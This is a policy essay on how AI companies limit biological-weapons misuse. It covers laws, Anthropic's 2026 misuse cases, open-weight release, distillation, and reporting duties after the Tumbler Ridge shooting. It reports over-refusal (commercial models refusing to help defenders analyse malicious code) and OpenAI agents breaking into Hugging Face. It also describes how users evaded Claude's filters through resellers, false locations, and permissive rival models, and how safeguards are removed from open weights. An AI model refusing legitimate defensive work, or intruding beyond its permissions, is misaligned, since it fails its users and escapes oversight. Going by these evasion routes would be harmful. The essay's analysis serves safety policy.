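The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers must always examine. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Act itself binds everyone who sells such a model in the EU, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

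California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Violations can be fined up to $1 million. New York's similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026.

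None of these laws specifies how often a model must refuse, which filters a company must use, or whether it must vet biologists. A company can also write a weak framework and follow it. The American laws mainly prohibit companies from breaking their promises or lying about them, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

The fullest duties in both states apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the developer no longer controls its use. A small company can therefore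 release a leading model while its revenue is too low for California's main duties to apply.

### What Anthropic found in 2026

The best public evidence of how gatekeeping works in practice is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude. The company wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic described five cases.

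| Research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a mosquito-borne virus that could make it more harmful | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of the group's research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Mostly clerical help, from Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Did not block it, since the plan focused on weakening a virus | A complete draft grant application in about an hour |
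| A catalogue of animal venoms, meant for new medicines | Largely did not block it, by design | The catalogue, and software to propose new molecules |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block it, by design | Help with the redesign and with progress reports |

The users were working scientists. Anthropic says it does not claim they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries for that reason. All five lines of research could serve medicine. The virus work in the first case, for example, could help produce a vaccine, but Anthropic grew suspicious because a military institute was to carry it out. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

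Andrew Weber, the outside reviewer, interpreted the activity as the work of state-sponsored weapons developers. Anthropic says only that scientists linked to worrying states routinely evade its controls to do dual-use research, and the published evidence supports this more modest reading. Secrecy about a grant application is suspicious, but Anthropic does not offer its services in these scientists' countries, so any of them who wanted to use Claude had to hide, including those working on cancer.

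Anthropic's stated reason for closing the accounts in the venom and toxin cases was that they had used Claude from a region it does not serve. The company may have had no better reason to give, since it could not prove intent. But a scientist banned for their location learns nothing about the norm against weapons work. Citing location also makes refusal look like American foreign policy, so it is harder to persuade developers in other countries to adopt the norm as their own.

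The bans did not last long either. The operator in the first case served dozens of life scientists through a single platform and was using Claude again within days of losing its accounts. In the smallpox-relative case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A company that does not know it is selling through a reseller cannot check the reseller's customers, and closing the account inconveniences the reseller more than the scientist. Anthropic concludes that filters are not enough for advanced biology capabilities and that only vetted users should have access to them.

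That conclusion suits a company whose business depends on controlling access. The report appeared two days after one of Anthropic's researchers resigned over safety, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Outsiders cannot check the cases, but a company inventing them as advertising would probably have left out the grant application that Claude drafted in an hour and the operator who came back within days.

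None of the five cases involves a lone attacker. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and it observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually unsophisticated. Filters therefore probably work best against novices with a grudge and worst against trained scientists with plausible projects. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were worried about such scientists.

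### When a refused user goes elsewhere

After Anthropic's filters blocked the virus work in the first case, the platform's developer had another company's more permissive model answer the questions that Claude would not. Refusal then does little to stop the user, and customers leave a strict company for a more permissive one. The second company could at least tighten its own filters, because it controlled the computers running the model.

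Nobody can act as gatekeeper for an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels research institute, explain that people can copy downloaded weights indefinitely and alter them to remove the safeguards. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. For example, people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Özcan and colleagues add that one company may publish, after hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

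A lax company can also copy the abilities of a strict company's model without its safeguards, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese laboratories. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories. According to the Semafor column, some experts also doubted the White House's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable.

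The lead of closed models over open ones is a rough measure of how long refusals can delay an attacker. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap in computer hacking, where the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

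GLM-5.2, which has been free to download since June 2026, has about the same general ability as GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI thought was close to giving novices dangerous help. No one has reported an attack with GLM-5.2. OpenAI may have been too cautious, general tests may be a poor guide to a model's usefulness for weapons, or six months may be too short a time to tell. OpenAI's filters on GPT-5.2 no longer keep that level of general ability from anyone who can run GLM-5.2.

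### How open-weight developers compare

Some developers of open-weight models restrict them more than others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The French safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two results can both be true, because a model may refuse some blunt questions and still carry out technical tasks that have a harmless explanation. Both tests understate the danger, because users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

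The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine leading developers for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first overall, while DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France failed. Mistral came last despite being based where AI law is strictest. Four of the nine companies, including the three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are based largely on what companies publish, so a secretive company may score worse than its safeguards deserve.

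Chinese developers grew more careful in the second half of 2026, though mainly about hacking. Kimi K3 had helped with offensive hacking without refusing in joint British and American tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has weaker offensive abilities. Tencent made similar cuts to its Hy4 model, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. Ding and Anderson link these changes to signals from the Chinese government, which in October proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

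Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that November that the hacking ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do real harm. Chinese companies may respond to the biological danger as they did to hacking. If they do, it will probably be because Beijing wants it. A norm that depends on one government can spread through a country's whole industry within months and disappear as quickly.

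### Limiting what a released model knows

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer who wants to publish its weights safely must make sure the model lacks the dangerous knowledge to begin with. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several small language models, then tried to teach the knowledge back. After further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, the models still performed poorly on questions about biological threats. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

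The method has two limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so filtering protects best against people who lack that information. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. A much stronger model might work out from ordinary biology what the filter removed. Bloomfield and colleagues have the same worry about their scheme for restricting virus data.

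Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a hostile user might achieve. The altered copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high biological risk, and was only slightly better at biology than open models already available. OpenAI therefore published the weights. Testing the worst case is much more informative than counting how often a model refuses harmful requests, and other developers could copy the test. But if every company compares its model with what is already available, each can truthfully say that it adds only a little risk, even while the total risk rises steadily.

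In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own website, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions over nine months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and warned organisations of security flaws in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to repair some software but far too short to prepare for a biological danger, since DNA sellers, laboratories and health agencies need months or years to change what they do.

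Özcan and colleagues propose full release for models that pass a risk assessment and restricted access for the rest. This would not affect most of today's small models. The proposal's weakness is that someone must set the thresholds, and in their survey of governments they found no agreed standard anywhere.

### The case for open release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Its staff tried to examine the malicious code with commercial American models, which refused because of their safety restrictions. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The incident is a strong argument for open-weight models because restrictions meant to stop attackers hindered the defenders.

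More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter that July. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked governments not to ban them, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and because outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. Anthropic did not sign. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights might well make safeguards harder to develop.

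The signatories have commercial interests too; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run models. But open weights have benefits whatever the signatories' motives. A hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve can use one without hiding, as most of the 35 research efforts Anthropic found could have done. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems.

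The argument that openness helps defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days and send the repair to everyone. Knowing how someone might alter a virus does not produce a vaccine nearly as quickly, and vaccinating people takes longer than updating software. Open models will probably help to develop medicines, but most of that help does not require the narrow body of knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* filtered out. The case for openness therefore supports publishing most models, but it does little to justify including dangerous biological knowledge in them.

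The Semafor column argues that a ban on open models would be unenforceable and that governments should prepare for powerful ones to be free to all. Stoica similarly doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. They are probably right about a complete ban, but only a few companies can train a leading model, and persuading them to leave out a narrow range of knowledge is a much smaller task.

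### What moves companies

Reputation matters most to companies that sell to cautious customers or expect regulation. Anthropic advertises its safety work, so a biological attack carried out with Claude's help would damage its reputation more than an attack using an anonymous copy of an open model would damage that of the model's developer. Public grades embarrass companies that want to appear responsible, but they seem to have had little effect on xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh.

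Staff have more influence than in most industries, because few people can do this work and rivals are eager to hire them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses to seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026.

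The norm against helping private attackers has survived those same years, and money explains much of why it has fared better than the norm against military work. Governments pay well for military AI, and any company that refuses to supply it loses the contracts to its rivals. Almost nobody pays for help with a private biological attack, so a company loses no important customer by refusing.

Liability has had less influence so far. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and courts may eventually use such cases to work out how to judge an AI company's care. Plaintiffs suing over a biological attack would have difficulty proving what the model added, especially if the attacker had used an altered copy of an open model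 on a private computer with no record of the conversation.

Customer demand mostly works against stronger safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform nearly as well as the leading models and are easy to adapt. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The committee compares the spread of Chinese models to that of cheap Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies kept buying for years after Congress had warned them. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would give customers a different supplier but would not by itself strengthen safeguards.

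Competition has already changed what the careful companies promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its 2023 promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that the world might be less safe if one careful company paused while others went ahead. The argument may be correct, but any company can make it, and if they all do, each company's restraint will depend on that of the least careful one.

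### When the laxer company gains users

In this market, though, lax companies attract most of their users through price and openness, and few of those users leave a stricter company because it won't discuss weapons. In Anthropic's 2025 test, its filters blocked fewer than one additional request in 250. A narrow filter would therefore have very little effect on how many customers a company attracts or keeps. This makes a narrow norm against helping with known weapons much more stable than the rule against foreign bribery that Crippa and colleagues studied, where a company that refused to pay a bribe lost the contract to another company.

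The norm becomes harder to keep as it covers more research. Anthropic now restricts a large range of dual-use biology on its strongest models, and each restriction gives some legitimate scientists a reason to leave. The operator of the platform in the first case made its service friendlier to academics by reducing refusals. Vetted access can win back some of these customers if it is quick and open to researchers in many countries. If it favours a few rich universities, everyone else will use open models, and the strict companies will no longer see how they use AI.

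Even if most companies follow a norm, a single company that doesn't can still supply attackers. A DNA company that has not been screening orders can start with its next customer, but a developer who regrets publishing a model's weights cannot recall them, and can only publish a safer model and hope that people prefer it. This makes the next few releases unusually important, and it is a reason to reach agreement before a model can help a novice carry out an attack. Campaigners against mirror life wanted similarly early agreement in their field.

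Companies that host open models could add a further check by placing filters around models they did not build and closing the accounts of people who seek help with an attack. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own, so most users of the largest open models have to rent computers or use somebody else's service. The laws in California and New York impose duties on developers but not on these hosts. Hosts also matter less each year, as smaller models that run on an ordinary computer catch up with the large ones of a year or two before.

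## Reporting would-be attackers, from therapists to chatbot companies

If a company closes the account of someone planning an attack, that person can still try another service. Police, relatives or doctors can do more, but only if somebody tells them. A friend, therapist or AI company employee who feels a duty to report can help stop even an attacker who rejects every norm against killing.

### How often attackers tell someone

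Attackers often give themselves away, which specialists in threat assessment call leakage. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) gives the main figures. Other people knew of the person's extremist beliefs in 79 percent of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended terrorist violence in 64 percent, and somebody knew specific details of the preparations in 58 percent. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) found that most of its 55 lone attackers were bad at keeping secrets and gave information away months or even years beforehand.

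Other counts are lower. The London security institute RUSI (2016) found leakage by 46 percent of lone-actor terrorists. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found it among 79 of 170 American mass shooters between 1966 and 2019, also about 46 percent. Only 35 of those 79, about a fifth of all the shooters, spoke specifically of a shooting, and the rest threatened violence in general. The study relied on public records, which may miss a remark to a friend. It also counted only completed attacks, so it left out any plot that failed because someone reported it.

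The people who hear of a plan are rarely professionals. Of the 79 shooters who revealed something, 15 told a coworker or boss and 14 a wife or girlfriend, while three told a mental health professional and two told the police. Two-thirds of the 79 did so face to face. Rose and Morrison found a similar pattern among 31 Americans inspired by the Islamic State, who voiced general support publicly online but tended to share their intentions and plans aloud with people they believed were fellow sympathisers.

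All this evidence comes from attacks with guns, knives and bombs. In the few biological and chemical cases, people also knew something, but that didn't prevent the attacks. About a dozen Rajneeshees knew of the plans in Oregon, and Bruce Ivins had alarmed colleagues and counsellors. A biological attack probably takes months of work, which leaves more time for the attacker to let something slip, but someone patient enough to finish may also be better at keeping quiet.

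### Why people who know stay silent

The US Secret Service examined 37 attacks on American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 81 percent of them at least one other person knew something of the plan, and in 59 percent more than one did. Nearly all of these people were friends, schoolmates or siblings. In *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence*, Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney (2008) investigated why so few had spoken up. They interviewed 15 young people, six from schools where a warning had averted an attack and nine from schools where the attack went ahead.

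Bystanders usually had time to report the plan. Where the records showed when a bystander had learned of it, only 19 percent had heard within the last few hours before the attack. Many didn't believe it. One remembered that the attacker "kept eating his pizza while discussing the event". Others thought they had longer to decide, or expected to get into trouble with teachers for speaking. One boy asked a parental figure, who told him to mind his own business, and the shooting happened the next day. The students who came forward usually trusted at least one adult at school and expected that person to take them seriously.

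The researchers interviewed only 15 of the 29 people they approached, so their study can't show how common each reason is. But silence seems to have remained common. According to ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, a later Secret Service study found that in two-thirds of school attacks, somebody had noticed a worrying message or behaviour and not reported it.

The bystanders in these accounts were unsure whether the threat was real and whether reporting it was right. None of them thought that shooting classmates was acceptable, so a stronger norm against murder would have changed little. A laboratory technician who is uneasy about a colleague has the same doubts and also fears ruining an innocent person's career. Peterson and colleagues cite evidence that anonymous reporting systems lead more students to come forward, and laboratories could copy these systems cheaply.

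### Therapists and the Tarasoff ruling

The professional norm for therapists favoured confidentiality, because patients speak freely only if they expect it. The Supreme Court of California changed this in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, was seeing a psychologist at the university's hospital in August 1969. According to the complaint, he told the psychologist he was going to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to destroy the psychologist's notes and take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her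 that October.

Under the common law, a person generally has no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those in danger. Courts make an exception when the person has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The judges held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

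The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists cannot predict violence and are wrong more often than right when they try. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that some warnings would save. The associations also argued that patients would stop confiding in their therapists. The majority accepted that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them, but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because these therapists had allegedly foreseen the killing. He thought therapists should not be liable for failing to predict violence, because nobody can predict it reliably.

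The psychologist had reported Poddar to the police, but they misjudged the danger, which shows that a report's usefulness depends on the judgement of whoever receives it. The court ruled that the police themselves had owed Tarasoff no duty to warn her.

Many other American states adopted some form of the duty, and several surveys found that it changed how therapists worked. Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues surveyed 872 therapists in 1987. Their paper, *Warning Third Parties* (1993), notes that therapists in earlier studies took the ruling as a duty to warn the victim, although the court had left them other choices. Successful lawsuits were rare. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 70 appeals on the subject between 1985 and 2006, with only six verdicts for the plaintiffs. Laws that required a warning seemed to protect therapists better than laws that allowed one,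 probably because a clear rule leaves less to argue about afterwards.

Duty-to-warn laws may have increased violence, the opposite of what the judges intended. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 5 percent. His explanation is that some patients who might have become violent avoided treatment because their therapist could report them. That is a large effect for a rule about therapy, since many killers would never have seen a therapist under any law, and other differences between the states may explain part of it. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to anyone whose work depends on people confiding in them.

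### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed their mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The attacker died there, apparently by suicide. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over discussions of gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened another.

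OpenAI said it had not reported the conversations because they did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. It also cited the user's privacy. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised to the town in a public letter for not alerting the police. Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

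Families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting began suing OpenAI in the United States. Seven cases followed in April, including one from the mother of a girl who died and another from a wounded 12-year-old. Teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). On 21 September the government of British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and want it to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. By then, 37 other lawsuits over the shooting had been filed in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

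Much of what the plaintiffs claim remains unproved.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged and closed the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI accepts this |
| Staff who reviewed the chats judged the user a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and leaders overruled them | Alleged in the complaints; OpenAI accepts only that the company decided against a report |
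| Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, had control of the decision | Alleged; OpenAI calls it false |
| ChatGPT encouraged the attacker or helped plan the killings | Alleged; the chats are not public |
| OpenAI put its reputation ahead of safety | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| A call to the police would have prevented the shooting | Alleged; nobody can know |

The chats could settle some of this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting but refused to show them to the provincial government. British Columbia is asking the court to order their release.

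The privacy defence looks weak because OpenAI already held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and the policy that applied in Canada let it pass personal data to the authorities to protect the public. British Columbia's lawyers also challenge the company's published guidelines for its models, under which ChatGPT should "assume best intentions" when a user's purpose is unclear. That instruction is reasonable for the great majority of conversations, but the court will have to decide whether it was reasonable in this user's conversations.

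*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is the hardest claim to assess. Police said after the shooting that they had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns, which they later returned to their owner. Officers who had already dealt with the attacker might have filed OpenAI's report and done nothing, as the Berkeley police did after questioning Poddar. They might equally have seen that a person known to be in crisis was now discussing gun violence, and gone back to remove any guns. Neither OpenAI nor the police had both the chats and the police file, which together would have been more alarming than either alone.

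### Permission to report and a duty to report

OpenAI was free to call the police in June 2025, but no known law required it to. American law lets online services decide whether to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens life. Courts may still find a duty by extending the reasoning in Tarasoff. A chatbot company does not treat its users, but some of them confide in its product much as they would in a therapist, and the company may be the only party that knows of the danger. However, a therapist has professional training and meets with one patient at a time, while the company has hundreds of millions of users it does not know.

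American companies must already report images of child sexual abuse that they find online, though they need not search for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to tell the authorities when they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life. Legislators wrote that rule with posts and uploads in mind, so how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot is less clear. California and New York require AI developers to report incidents, but these are mainly failures of the developers' own models and controls, so the requirements would not cover a customer who talks about shooting people.

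British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. Such a change would punish a company after an attack, but it would not specify when reviewers should report a user, which OpenAI's staff needed to know in 2025.

The experience of therapists suggests that a definite rule on reporting works better than general permission, since a reviewer who knows exactly what the law requires has less reason to wait for an executive's approval. But such a rule is hard to write, because a company that must report what it finds but need not look has an incentive to look less, while a duty to look would require it to monitor everyone's private conversations.

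### A million false alarms

Even a very good detector would mostly flag innocent people, because planned attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about a million innocent people. Anyone it flagged would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a planner.

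Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. For example, one reviewer might recognise 90 percent of the real planners and clear 99 percent of the innocent users, and a second, equally good reviewer might then check the users who were not cleared.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Planners still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
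| After one reviewer | 89 | 10,000 | About 1 in 113 |
| After a second reviewer | 80 | 100 | About 4 in 9 |

The company could afford to have people review the cases. At ten minutes each, reading a million cases once would take about 167,000 hours, the yearly work of fewer than 100 people. But this estimate favours the company by assuming that the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of users only once. If it did so every month, reviewers would face about 12 million cases a year. The 0.1 percent rate is also optimistic, since Anthropic's filters stopped a larger share of ordinary requests in its 2025 test, although that test counted requests rather than users.

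Reviewers are good at clearing easy cases, where a detector may miss that the user is writing a crime novel, studying a past massacre or playing a game. They can also read the whole conversation and notice when months of vague anger turn into questions about a particular building.

The last row of the table is probably out of reach, though, because it assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Once the novelists are screened out, the remaining cases are people who do sound dangerous, and both reviewers have only the same text to judge by. Neither can question the user, as a therapist could, or find out whether there is a gun in the house. Most people who sound dangerous never attack anyone. In *The Base Rate Study*, a survey of 2,108 members of the general public, 7.8 percent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and attacks are far less common. Reviewers also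 can't catch a planner whom the detector missed or who never mentioned the plan.

If the complaints over Tumbler Ridge are accurate, the detector flagged the right person, the reviewers recognised the danger, and the failure came in the decision that followed. In that case, better software would have made no difference, but a rule letting trained reviewers go to the police without their superiors' consent might have.

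Requiring an imminent threat is another weakness, and a worse one for biological attacks than for shootings. The requirement reduces false alarms, but the Tumbler Ridge attack was eight months away when OpenAI closed the attacker's account. Someone trying to grow a virus might be at an early stage for even longer, so a company that waited for an imminent threat would miss the most useful time to report. For plans that could kill very many people, the seriousness of the threat is a better test for reporting than how soon the attack might come.

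### Privacy, wrongful suspicion and services nobody watches

Under the invented numbers, a company that reported every case after one review would send police to the homes of 10,000 innocent people to find 89 planners. Some of those visits would do harm, since sending an armed officer to a suicidal teenager's door is dangerous. A report could also stay in someone's police records for years, with no trial where they could contest it. And a global company has to decide which countries' police to tell. A rule that sends warnings to Canadian police would, in a dictatorship, give the authorities a list of people who had expressed anger at the government.

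Not every case needs to go to the police first. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who revealed their plans had seven times the odds of having been in counselling as those who did not. Shooters who had been suicidal beforehand were also more likely to reveal their plans, but the study found no link with wanting fame. Peterson and colleagues think revealing a plan is often a cry for help, and that an inappropriate response will deter others from speaking up. Their groups are small and the estimates imprecise, but the findings support sending ambiguous cases to people trained in crisis work and reporting to the police only the plans that reviewers find most serious.

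Reporting may also drive users away, as the duty to warn may have driven patients from therapy. People who expect the company to read their chats can run an open-weight model on their own computer instead. Nobody has measured how many would do this. The Tumbler Ridge attacker did not switch, but returned to ChatGPT with a second account after OpenAI closed the first. This is only one case, but it fits Schuurman and colleagues' description of lone attackers as careless about secrecy.

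The most skilled people are the most likely to leave. The scientists Anthropic caught in 2026 were already hiding behind resellers and false locations, and a virologist planning murder could do at least as much. Reporting by chatbot companies is therefore likely to catch distressed and careless people, who are more often dangerous with a gun than with a pathogen. A colleague or relative is still best placed to notice a trained biologist planning an attack, because they see the biologist's laboratory hours and changes of mood as well as their words, and have to judge one person they know rather than search among a billion strangers.
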